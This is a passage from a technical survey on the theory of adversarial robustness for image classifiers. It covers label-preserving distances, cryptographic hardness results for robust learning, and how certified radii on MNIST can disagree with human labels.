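The distance's errors may also all involve a small set of bad inputs, with perfect alignment among the others. Suppose 1% of the data is bad and there are ten equally common classes. If one exemplar is picked at random from each class, all ten are good with probability at least 90%. When they are, the nearest-exemplar rule errs only on bad inputs, and so on at most 1% of the data.

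Balcan, Blum and Vempala, in *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, show that a learner can recover most of the classification without labels from a distance with a few bad inputs. Their method uses only the pairwise similarities to build a tree that divides the data into ever smaller groups. If the bad inputs are a fraction ν of the data and every class holds more than 5ν of it, some selection of groups from the tree matches the true classes on all but about a fraction ν of the inputs. Simpler methods are more fragile. For example, one bad input that is highly similar to everything can cause an algorithm that merges the most similar groups first to fail. If inputs are merely more similar on average to their own class, no single tree is enough, but the learner can still produce a list of groupings, one of which is nearly right, and the length of the list does not depend on the amount of data.

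### Distances that are right nearby

All these conditions compare inputs across whole classes, even the "good neighborhood" property in *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), which sounds local. It requires that most of each point's *n* nearest neighbours belong to its class, where *n* is the size of that class. For an image of a 3 in MNIST, *n* is in the thousands.

A certificate needs only a label-preserving ball around each input it covers. Inputs inside the ball around x must share x's label, but inputs that share the label may lie anywhere, and the distance may rank inputs outside the ball in any order. Every norm meets this condition at every input that is not on a class boundary, if the radius is small enough. For the number 0.3, for example, any radius below 0.3 works, even though ordinary distance is badly misaligned there.

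The radius cannot be the same everywhere. If every input had a label-preserving ball of one fixed radius under a norm, a series of changes smaller than that radius could turn any 3 into any 5 without the label ever changing, which is impossible. So the usual assumption that changes of size ε preserve the label can hold for typical inputs but not for all inputs. How many inputs it fails for depends on how much of the data lies near a class boundary. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) studies how the share of data within a given distance of a system's decision boundary grows with that distance. The same quantity, measured for the oracle's boundary, is the share of inputs for which a fixed radius is too large. For example, if the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the label changes at 0, a radius of 0.05 is too large for 5% of them.

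An elementary bound, also without a published source, relates the size of such balls to the difficulty of the classification task. Suppose that m labelled inputs each have a label-preserving ball of known radius, and that the balls together contain all but a fraction η of the data. A classifier can then label a new input by finding a ball that contains it and copying the label of the ball's centre. If several balls contain the input, their centres all share its true label, so any of them will do. The classifier can err only on inputs outside the balls, so its error is at most η. It needs at most m distance evaluations per input and no training.

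If label-preserving balls around 1,000 labelled digits covered 99% of all digits, for example, those 1,000 labels would be enough to classify digits with an error of at most 1%. Anyone who claims to have a distance with such large label-preserving balls therefore claims to have nearly solved the task, much as in Lemma 4. Finding two images with different labels in the same ball would disprove the claim, but finding none in a dataset proves little. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large version of MNIST, with its tidied digits, might not contain the altered digits that disprove the claim.

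Knowing that each small ball contains a single label helps much less when the inputs have many dimensions. If a square with sides of length 1 is divided into cells with sides of 0.1, and each cell contains a single label, one labelled example from each of the 100 cells is enough to label the whole square. If the data are spread evenly, even 300 random examples leave only about 5% of the data in cells without an example. With inputs of 20 numbers instead of two, there are 10²⁰ cells of the same width. A million examples then reach at most one cell in 10¹⁴, and the bound on the error is almost 100%. A learner may still do far better than this bound, but almost entirely by using other regularities in the data.

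Cells must also be small enough to follow the class boundary. If the boundary is a straight line at 0.555, parallel to one side of the square, it cuts through 10 of the 100 cells, and each of those 10 contains both labels. Cells with sides of 0.01 reduce the share with both labels from 10% to 1%, but there are 10,000 of them in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in 20 dimensions.

The numbers are more extreme for images with 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 spans at most 0.8 of each pixel's range, so it fills at most 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶, of the space of all such images. That radius is already large enough to change the true label of many digits. Real digits occupy only a small part of the space, so covering them may take far fewer than 10⁷⁶ balls, but the radius alone gives no reason to expect a manageable number.

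An artificial task from Tramèr and colleagues shows that how much of the data a label-preserving ball can cover depends heavily on the distance. The first number in each input is 1/2 for one class and −1/2 for the other, and the oracle labels inputs by the sign of that number alone. The remaining numbers are mostly random noise. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a ball of radius 0.4 around any data point is label-preserving, because no change of that size can flip the sign. But another input falls inside the ball only if each of its noise values is within 0.4 of the corresponding value at the centre. With 20 independent noise values whose standard deviation is at least 1, each ball contains less than one ten-billionth of the data. Under a distance that compares only the first numbers, balls of the same radius are also label-preserving and two of them cover all the data, but choosing that distance amounts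 to knowing which feature determines the label.

One can sometimes justify a small radius without any such knowledge. If a change to an image is too faint for anyone to see, it should not alter the answer of a panel that judges by sight, whatever the image shows. The exceptions are borderline images, on which the panel's answer may be unstable anyway. This argument relies on the limits of eyesight and requires neither a classifier nor an aligned distance. It no longer applies once changes become visible, because some visible changes alter the label and others do not, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the classes.

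## When is the learning problem computationally hard?

Lemma 4 leaves open whether any oracle is hard to learn. A proof of hardness needs an oracle whose labels no efficient learner can predict. Cryptographers have designed functions with this property.

### Labels that depend on a secret key

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions Fₛ, one for each key s, where a key is a random string of bits. Anyone with the key can quickly compute Fₛ(x), which is 0 or 1. A polynomial-time algorithm without the key may request Fₛ(x) for inputs of its choice, but it can do only negligibly better than guessing at telling the answers from those of a function with a random bit at every input. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) notes that such functions exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute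 but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one exists, but most of cryptography depends on the assumption.

Let Fₛ supply the labels, so that O(x) is "positive" if Fₛ(x) = 1 and "negative" otherwise. Suppose an efficient learner could turn labelled examples from any such oracle into an aligned distance. The following test would then expose the pseudorandom function. (The argument has no published source, but it only combines Lemma 4 with the definition above.)

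1. Request the labels of many random inputs and let the learner build a distance from them.
2. Keep one positive and one negative example as exemplars.
3. Draw 20 new inputs, predict for each one the label of the nearer exemplar, and then request the true labels.

If the labels come from Fₛ, alignment makes all 20 predictions correct. If they come from coin flips, the label of a new input is independent of the labels the learner saw, so each prediction is right half the time, and all 20 are right about once in a million attempts. The test would distinguish the two cases in polynomial time, which contradicts the definition. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner of aligned distances works for these oracles.

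When the oracle is pseudorandom, an efficient learner cannot even find a distance that orders triples noticeably better than chance, because an error noticeably below 1/2 would be enough to distinguish Fₛ from a random function.

The distance is simple, since a program for the 0/1 distance built from Fₛ only has to store the key. By the standard PAC bound for a finite class, about 9,300 examples are enough for a 128-bit key. With 99% probability, every key that fits that many examples has an error of at most 1%, so the learner only needs to find one that fits. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

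### A correct distance can leave robust learning hard

Learning a robust classifier can be computationally infeasible even when we are given a distance with a label-preserving ball of the required size around every data point. This can happen even for a task on which ordinary learning is trivial.

The standard construction encodes the real input with an error-correcting code and adds the label as one extra bit. The code adds redundancy so that a receiver can recover the message after some bits have flipped. Gourdeau and colleagues use the simplest code, which repeats each bit an odd number of times. For example, if the real input is 10 and its label under some rule c is 1, repeating each bit three times gives the encoded input 111 000 1, where the last bit is the label. An attacker may flip one bit.

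| Encoded input | What the attacker did | Label bit | Majority in each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 000 1 | nothing | 1 | 10 |
| 101 000 1 | flipped one copy | 1 | 10 |
| 111 000 0 | flipped the label bit | 0 | 10 |

The oracle takes the majority in each block, ignores the last bit and applies c. Flipping one bit of an encoded input cannot change any block's majority, so the oracle's label stays the same within Hamming distance 1 of every encoded input. A classifier that copies the last bit makes no errors on unaltered data but fails when that bit is flipped. Computing the label as the oracle does would make a classifier robust, but building it requires knowing c.

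An efficient robust learner would therefore also learn c. Given ordinary examples of c, each a hidden input with its label, we encode each input, append its label as the last bit, and give the results to the robust learner. To classify a new hidden input, we encode it and append 0. The result is either a proper encoded input or one bit flip away from one, so the robust classifier almost always labels it correctly. If c is a pseudorandom function, no efficient learner can learn it.

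The toy version is easy to learn because two hidden bits allow only 16 possible rules. Learning becomes hard when the hidden input is long. Making 2t + 1 copies of each bit protects against t flips, but this code is wasteful. For 100 hidden bits and t = 10, the encoded input has 2,101 bits, and the attacker may flip fewer than 0.5% of them. Degwekar and colleagues use better codes, which tolerate flips in one eighth of the bits. Their attacker always sets the label bit to 0, and no efficient learner can find a classifier that does better than chance against this attack.

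Gourdeau and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that some class of rules is hard to learn on average. Their proof covers both the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions of robust error. It also holds when the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses, as long as the original class is still hard to learn with those labels.

### Why classifiers might be vulnerable

The trick of adding the label to the input comes from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, who asked why attackers could fool all known classifiers. Together with a case that a later paper added, their list has five possible explanations:

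- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but running it takes too long.
- A fast one exists, but finding it takes too much data.
- The data are sufficient, but training takes too long.
- An efficient training method exists, and researchers have not found it yet.

If a finite family of classifiers contains a robust one for the task, the number of examples needed to find a robust classifier grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples. This suggests that the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data. However, the method compares all the candidates on the training set, which can take exponential time.

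The evidence for slow training concerns statistical-query learners. Such a learner queries averages over the data, such as the share of images that are labelled "seven" and have a white top-left pixel, and receives each answer with a small error. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent and most other standard methods work this way. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries with an error of at most τ, so roughly ten million examples are enough for 1,000 queries with an error of at most 0.01.

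Bubeck and colleagues start from Gaussian noise in d dimensions and pick a few hidden directions at random. Along these directions the two classes lie far apart, but their averages closely match those of noise, so a statistical query that does not target the hidden directions gets nearly the same answer for both classes. An extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but an attacker can erase this information with a tiny change. With unlimited time, a learner could find a robust classifier from a polynomial number of examples. But any statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust to even the smallest changes, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

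This proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only learners that use statistical queries, which excludes nearest-neighbour rules, for example. Bubeck and colleagues believe that no efficient method can solve their task, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The only problems they know of that are exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but easy for other algorithms involve systems of linear equations over finite fields.

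Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the restriction on learners with the cryptographic assumption that pseudorandom generators exist, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. If one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the other of generator outputs from 500-bit seeds, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so almost every random string differs from all the outputs in more than 100 places. A robust classifier therefore exists that tolerates about 50 flipped bits in either class, but it takes too long to run, and no efficient classifier does better than chance.

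To create a task in which only the training is slow, the construction uses a generator with a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the generator's outputs recognisable. Here the secret is a pair of large primes, and the generator works with their product N. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the outputs quickly, but doing so without them is infeasible under the quadratic residuosity assumption, the assumption that it is hard to tell squares from certain non-squares modulo N.

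Bubeck and colleagues claim that the classifier with the trapdoor is both fast and robust to large changes, but Degwekar and colleagues point out a gap. The trapdoor recognises intact outputs, so a robust classifier has to undo the attacker's flips by trying all combinations. With 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million combinations for three flips and about 2.6 × 10²³ for ten. The classifier is efficient only for a constant number of flips, and whether a faster one exists is an open question in number theory. The construction with an error-correcting code closes the gap because decoding undoes the flips directly.

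Degwekar and colleagues also give a task that does not need a label bit. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit inverted. A learner can separate clean examples with linear algebra, and can even generate new examples of both classes. Once an attacker flips a few random bits, however, separating the classes amounts to "learning parity with noise", a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A classifier with secret information about the code tolerates about 0.1√m flips among m bits, compared with 0.1m for one with unlimited time. For m = 10,000, the limits are about 10 and 1,000 flips. Knowing exactly how the data arise is therefore not enough for robust learning, even when the distance is correct.

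### How large a budget can a simple rule tolerate?

These tasks all contain a cryptographic secret. Robust learning can also fail for very simple rules, because the learner lacks information rather than computing time. Suppose that the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and that the two bits agree in all the data. The learner cannot tell from any amount of data which bit is the label. An attacker who flips one of them creates an input on which the two rules disagree, so the learner has to guess. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this example to every nontrivial class of rules, showing that under the exact-in-the-ball definition, no learner is robust for every rule in the class and every data distribution, even against one flipped bit.

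Gourdeau and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, rules that give the label "positive" when all the bits in some fixed set are 1, on uniformly random input bits. They found that an efficient learner is robust if the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of bits n, but that no learner can be robust with a polynomial number of examples if the budget grows any faster.

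An example with n = 1,000 and two possible rules shows why. Each rule requires 40 particular bits to be 1, and the rules have no bits in common. A random input satisfies at least one of them with a probability of about 2 in 10¹², so a million examples will almost certainly all have negative labels, whichever rule is true. But with a probability of 56%, a random input has at least 20 ones among the second rule's 40 bits. An attacker who may flip 20 bits can then set the rest to 1, which satisfies the second rule and almost never the first. The two rules therefore disagree on some input within 20 flips of at least 56% of inputs. Wherever they disagree, any classifier is wrong under one of the rules, so its robust error is at least 28% under at least one of them.

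This is consistent with the finding of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that data are rarely the obstacle, because their method uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, which does not require the oracle's labels inside each ball. Their finding covers monotone conjunctions under that definition because there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them on 1,000 bits, and the logarithm of that number is small. If the learner can ask for labels inside each ball, the difficulty disappears under the exact definition too. The learner starts from the input in which all bits are 1, sets one bit at a time to 0 and asks for the label. The label is negative exactly when that bit belongs to the rule, so 1,000 questions reveal the whole rule.

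In the 2021 extended version of their paper, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that logarithmic budgets are also safe for some decision lists, which apply simple tests in order and return the label of the first one that succeeds. The data need not be uniform, as long as flipping one bit of an input changes its probability by at most a bounded factor. It is an open problem whether logarithmic budgets are safe under uniform data for every rule that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

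### What efficient learners can do with a known distance

The best positive results so far are two from 2026, each of which relies on a strong assumption. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and distance is Euclidean. It makes no assumption about the labels, which may be noisy or fit no simple rule. Its learner performs nearly as well as the best classifier in a reference class, a goal known as agnostic learning.

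The reference class contains every classifier with a boundary profile of at most K, meaning that for every radius r, a random input lies within r of the classifier's boundary with probability at most Kr. For K = 1 and r = 0.05, at most 5% of inputs lie that close. The learner returns a classifier whose error exceeds the lowest error in the class by at most ε. The fraction of inputs within r of this classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr. Its robust error is at most its error plus this fraction.

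Earlier methods fitted a polynomial to the labels and achieved the accuracy but not the robustness, because the polynomial could change sign in many places. Limiting how much the polynomial varies within each ball of radius r would help, but computing this variation is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues add one coordinate to the polynomial, which acts as a distance from the input. They require the slope in the original coordinates to stay below the slope in the new one, apart from small violations. After some smoothing, the polynomial's values at r and −r in the new coordinate bound its variation in the ball, and the learner can compute these values easily.

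When Kr is at most on the order of ε, the running time is about d^(K²/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but far from practical. For example, with K = 1, ε = 0.1 and the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the formula gives 784¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹ steps.

The result is consistent with the cryptographic ones because K is very large for the hard tasks. Suppose a pseudorandom function computes labels from the signs of d Gaussian numbers. For small r, a random input has some coordinate within r of zero with probability about 0.8dr, and flipping that coordinate's sign changes the label half the time. So K is at least about 0.4d, and the exponent grows with d².

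*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the data and allows any perturbation set, as long as it is given to the learner. The main theorem requires that some classifier in a given class have zero robust error. The learner also has a subroutine that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on a training set. Adversarial training, which trains a network on both original and altered inputs, approximates this subroutine in practice.

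Using the subroutine once can fail, even for very simple classes. Montasser's learner draws many random samples from the training data, runs the subroutine on each, and takes a majority vote. This works because any single change to an input usually fools only a few of the resulting classifiers, even if an attacker can fool each of them with a different change. With n examples, the robust error is at most on the order of D/n, where D is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best earlier bound on the number of examples was exponential in D.

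The number of votes depends on the dual VC dimension, a related measure in which inputs and classifiers swap roles. The dual VC dimension can be as large as 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 (2,047 for D = 10), although it is close to D for many natural classes. Montasser also proves that some classes require this many calls to the subroutine, however much data the learner has.

The method is efficient only if its subroutine is. For the task with the encoded pseudorandom function, the subroutine would have to find a classifier equivalent to one with the secret key, so that step contains all the computational hardness. Montasser's theorem therefore shows that robust learning needs little data when the perturbation set is known, but it does not establish how much computing time it needs.

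### When the distance arrives after training

In practice, nobody can fully specify which changes to an image people would overlook. These include small shifts and rotations as well as changes to a few pixels. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) study what happens if the designer must train the classifier before learning which distance limits the attacker.

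They use weighted Hamming distances. An input has n features, each feature i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the distance between two inputs is the sum of the weights of the features in which they differ:

d(x, x′) = sum of wᵢ over all i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ.

The attacker must keep this distance below 1. A feature of weight 1 is therefore protected, because changing it alone brings the distance to 1. All other features have weight 1/n, so the attacker can change any number of them as long as at least one feature is protected. Each choice of protected features gives a different distance, and all of these distances are metrics.

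In a small example, each of three features is an encryption of the label, 0 or 1, under its own secret key. Each distance in the family protects two of the three features. Döttling and colleagues simplify the learning problem by giving the learner all three keys, but each key is so long that storing it takes a lot of memory.

- A model with all three keys decrypts every feature and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change only one feature, so the vote is correct under every distance in the family.
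- If the designer knows the distance before training, one key is enough, as long as it belongs to a protected feature.
- If the designer does not know the distance and the model holds only one key, the attacker can pick a distance that leaves that feature unprotected and replace it with an encryption of the opposite label. This change costs 1/3. The model cannot read the other two features, so it returns the wrong label.

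The attacker does not need to know in advance which key the model holds. With three features, trying each one is enough.

To stop a learner from succeeding with only part of each key, the full construction uses big-key encryption, in which secret keys are random ℓ-bit strings but public keys and encrypted messages are short. If a model can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 noticeably better than chance, an efficient procedure can extract the entire secret key from the model. A model that stores only part of the key therefore cannot distinguish them that well. Döttling and colleagues build such a scheme from standard cryptographic assumptions.

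When there are many features, the attacker finds the model's keys by testing the features one at a time. The attacker uses the public keys to create two sets of test inputs, ordinary ones and ones in which the first feature encrypts the wrong label. If the model's accuracy differs noticeably between the sets, the model must hold the first key, and the attacker restores that feature. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the wrong label in that feature for all later tests. Repeating this for each remaining feature shows the attacker which features the model depends on.

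These tests take polynomial time but would need a very large number of inputs. Small losses of accuracy can add up over the features, so with 10,000 features the attacker must measure accuracy to within about 1/60,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes nearly ten billion test inputs per feature for 99% confidence in each measurement.

The model's size limits how many features it can depend on. If it depended on k + 1 features, one could extract k + 1 random keys from it. These keys have (k + 1)ℓ bits in total, so a much smaller model cannot contain them. A model of at most kℓ bits thus depends on at most k features. The attacker picks a distance that leaves these features unprotected and replaces them with encryptions of the wrong label.

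Theorem 1 of Döttling and colleagues puts the pieces together, for a family of distances and n features:

- If the learner knows the distance, a model of size ℓ can be robust.
- A model of size nℓ can be robust under every distance in the family.
- For every efficient classifier with a model smaller than nℓ/2, an efficient attacker can choose a distance from the family and fool it.

The paper illustrates this with n = 10⁴ features, keys of ℓ = 10¹⁰ bits and k = n/4, and states that no model smaller than 2.5 · 10¹² is robust. The bound should be ten times larger, because 2,500 keys of 10¹⁰ bits have 2.5 · 10¹³ bits in total. The printed claim is still true, since any model below the printed bound is also below the correct one, but it understates the result. A model for one known distance needs about 1.25 gigabytes, while a model that resists a distance chosen later needs more than 3 terabytes,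 2,500 times as much.

This bound limits the size of the model, not the time needed to learn a distance. The learner receives the keys, and writing down a distance takes only 10,000 bits, one for each feature. Döttling and colleagues explain that without a limit on size, the model has a trivial solution, which is to store the entire training set and do the learning once the distance is known. In practice, if designers train a compact classifier before they learn or correct the distance, the classifier may discard information it will need later.

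### Are the hard tasks too artificial?

The hardness results rely on artificial tasks, in which images are encrypted or the label is printed in a corner. They show that no efficient method works for every task, but they leave open whether one works for digits or street scenes. Similar cryptographic arguments show that some ordinary classification tasks are hard to learn, yet neural networks still learned to classify images.

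Degwekar and colleagues prove a formal version of the objection. Suppose that a task has an efficient robust classifier but that no efficient learner can find one. Applying the attacker to examples of both classes then produces two collections that are very different, since the robust classifier separates them, but that no efficient learner can tell apart. Any such pair can be used to build a one-way function and, under further natural conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images produced cryptography. They suggest, optimistically, that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks and that researchers have not found the right algorithm.

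The theorem is less reassuring than this reading suggests, because it applies only if one efficient attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient learner can find, as the attacker who erases the label bit does. Real attackers usually tailor their changes to a particular model. If every learnable classifier had its own weaknesses but no single attack worked on all of them, the task would still be hard in practice, but this argument would not yield a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most cryptographers also already believe that one-way functions exist, so a task that implied their existence would be surprising but not contradictory.

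For natural distributions, the most precise results are for Gaussian data. Lange and colleagues list boundary profiles for several kinds of classifier. A halfspace is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. The table omits constants. Its last column, which follows from their formula for small radii, also omits logarithmic factors.

| Shape of the positive class | Boundary profile K | Running time: d to the power |
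|---|---|---|
| Ball | constant | 1/ε² |
| Intersection of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/ε² |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε² |
| Any convex set | d^(1/4) | √d/ε² |

For fixed m and ε, all of these running times except the one for convex sets are polynomial in d. A statistical-query lower bound for the class of all classifiers with boundary profile K nearly matches the running time, and it holds even when the learner only has to be accurate. Under Gaussian data, requiring robustness to small changes therefore adds little to the running time of agnostic learning, whereas in the cryptographic tasks it makes a trivial problem infeasible. Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to a broader family of bell-shaped distributions under an unproven assumption about polynomial approximation.

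No comparable theorem exists for photographs or handwritten digits. The distribution of such images is unknown, and it is certainly not Gaussian in the pixels. The lower bounds also do not apply directly, because they describe how computing time grows with input length, while the MNIST problem has a fixed input length of 784 pixels and a single fixed oracle. In principle, a short, fast program could have the right answer for that oracle built in, but the theory gives no estimate of how long it would take to find that program.

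## What does a certificate prove when its distance is misaligned?

Nobody has an aligned distance for images, so certificates use norms, and every norm is misaligned with any realistic oracle. The proofs are still correct, but they establish less than readers often assume.

### From a constant answer to a correct one

The theorem behind a certificate is about the classifier alone, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) accordingly defines the certified radius in terms of the prediction, not the true label. Readers usually want to know something else, namely whether the classifier is right about every input x′ in the ball. That conclusion, f(x′) = O(x′), needs three equalities:

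- f(x′) = f(x), which the certificate proves
- f(x) = O(x), which a labelled test set confirms
- O(x) = O(x′), which holds if the ball is label-preserving

Researchers usually assume that every input in the ball has the same true label as the original, but their definitions often leave this unstated. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) calls a classifier robust if it assigns everything in the ball "to the correct class", but its formula compares each prediction with the original input's label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) introduces the radius as a measure of how "invariant" a prediction is, then treats it as a guarantee that no smaller attack can cause a misclassification. In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security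 risks.

In deployment, nobody checks that f(x) = O(x) either. The classifier receives x′, which an attacker may have altered, and computes the certified radius around x′. If the attacker moved the input by less than that radius, the classifier would have given the original input x the same answer. The user then knows that the alteration did not change the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

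How much certified accuracy proves depends on how many of the balls are label-preserving, as a short calculation, not taken from a published source, shows. Let A be the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Let B be the share of inputs whose ball of radius ε is label-preserving. At least A + B − 1 of the inputs have both properties, and the classifier is right throughout their balls. At least A − B have a certificate but a ball with more than one true label, so the classifier is wrong somewhere in that ball. The share of inputs with an entirely correct ball, which is the accuracy under the exact-in-the-ball definition, therefore lies between A + B − 1 and 1 − A + B. If A is 87%, this share is at least 86% when B is 99% and at most 25% when B is 12%.

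### Why no radius avoids both kinds of error

The tradeoff described earlier depends on r(x), the distance from x to the nearest input with a different proper label. A certificate with a radius smaller than r(x) can leave out inputs that share the label of x. It proves nothing about those inputs, though the classifier may still label them correctly. A radius larger than r(x) is worse, because the certificate then covers an input that the classifier must get wrong, and so proves that the classifier makes an error.

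Tramèr and colleagues derive the tradeoff for every misaligned distance, which is slightly too broad. A distance is also misaligned if a garbage input lies too close to x, but r(x) does not depend on garbage inputs. Suppose all inputs with the same label as x lie within distance 1 of x, the nearest input with another proper label is at distance 2, and one garbage input is at distance 0.5. The distance is misaligned, but a radius of 1.5 covers every input with the same label as x and none with another proper label.

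For photographs, the tradeoff arises whenever a small ℓ2 change can cover or replace the object of interest, like the goldfinch in the earlier example. The ℓ∞ norm has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print, although random noise of that size is meaningless to a viewer.

Both kinds of error can also come from a single flaw in the classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Its classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. The classifier is nearly perfect on test data because those coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared distance.

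An attacker can cause a sensitivity error by moving an outer point along its own sphere, shifting length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier calls it "inner". An attacker can also cause an invariance error by changing only the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it reaches the outer sphere. This takes a change of about 0.7 for a typical point, and the classifier still calls it "inner". Testing with only one kind of attack can miss the flaw, because sensitivity attacks never work on inner points and invariance attacks never work on outer ones.

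### Digits on which people and the certificate disagree

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether certified balls are label-preserving on MNIST, which many researchers then considered close to solved. Their automated attack started from 100 random test images and worked as follows:

1. Take training images of other digits and make many variants, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and changes in size of up to 50%.
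2. Find the variant closest to the test image.
3. Change the test image towards that variant, within the budget.

For the ℓ0 norm, they marked the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the brightness range and grouped them. They tried every combination of groups and used a generative model to select the result that looked most like the new digit. This halved the size of the change, and successful examples altered 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ norm, they searched only target digits that tend to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moved every pixel towards the target by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on the change.

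Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label other than the original. The evaluators were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two, so ordinary disagreement explains little of the result.

| Norm and budget | How the researchers made the images | Images whose label changed |
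|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

(The ℓ0 counts contain a slip. The paper reports 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged ones and 18 images without consensus, which makes 107.)

Loss of contrast helps explain the jump between 0.3 and 0.4. MNIST images are mostly black and white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can lighten the black background to 0.3 and dim a white stroke to 0.7, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. A budget of 0.4 reduces it to 0.2, so the original digit almost disappears. With 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be certified at that budget on two images with different labels.

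In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated images with that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the handmade images, agreement fell to 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. Such low agreement is expected from a classifier that hardly ever changes its answer, since people relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

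The handmade images give the better estimate of B, because a single digit with another label is enough to rule out a ball. If 88% of the balls contain such a digit, B is at most 12%, and the calculation above limits the accuracy under the exact definition to 25%. The sample was small, but even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, where 76% of the balls contain such a digit, the limit is 37%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the proof is mathematically correct but does not provide 87% robust accuracy.

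Models without certificates showed the same pattern. On the ℓ0 images whose label had changed, an ordinary network matched the human label 80% of the time, while five models built to resist some kind of attack matched it between 27% and 58% of the time. One of the five, Binary-ABS, had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, but it matched the human label on only 8% of the images whose label had changed within that budget.

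Jacobsen and colleagues show how such a failure can arise, using a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding makes the classifier very robust, because a black pixel raised to 0.4 becomes black again. But an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, and the classifier then gives both the same label.

### Why the test set does not reveal the error

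The model of Zhang and colleagues scored well on test images despite its wrong invariances, partly because training images with different labels are far enough apart for large balls around them not to overlap. A classifier can be constant on each of two such balls, with a different label on each, only if they do not overlap, which under a norm means that the images are more than 2ε apart. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the images need to differ by more than 0.8 in only one pixel, as they typically do where a white stroke in one crosses black background in the other.

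The classifier must also do well on new images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and withstand large changes but do not determine the true label. They show this in the artificial task from the earlier discussion of label-preserving balls. A hidden value z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of:

- x₁ = z/2, whose sign is the oracle's label
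- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

Outside the dataset, k is large. For k = 100, x₂ matches the oracle's label only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. But dataset builders clean their data and discard unusual inputs. The model represents this by setting k = 1 + α inside the dataset, where α is small. For α = 0.02, x₂ matches the label 99% of the time.

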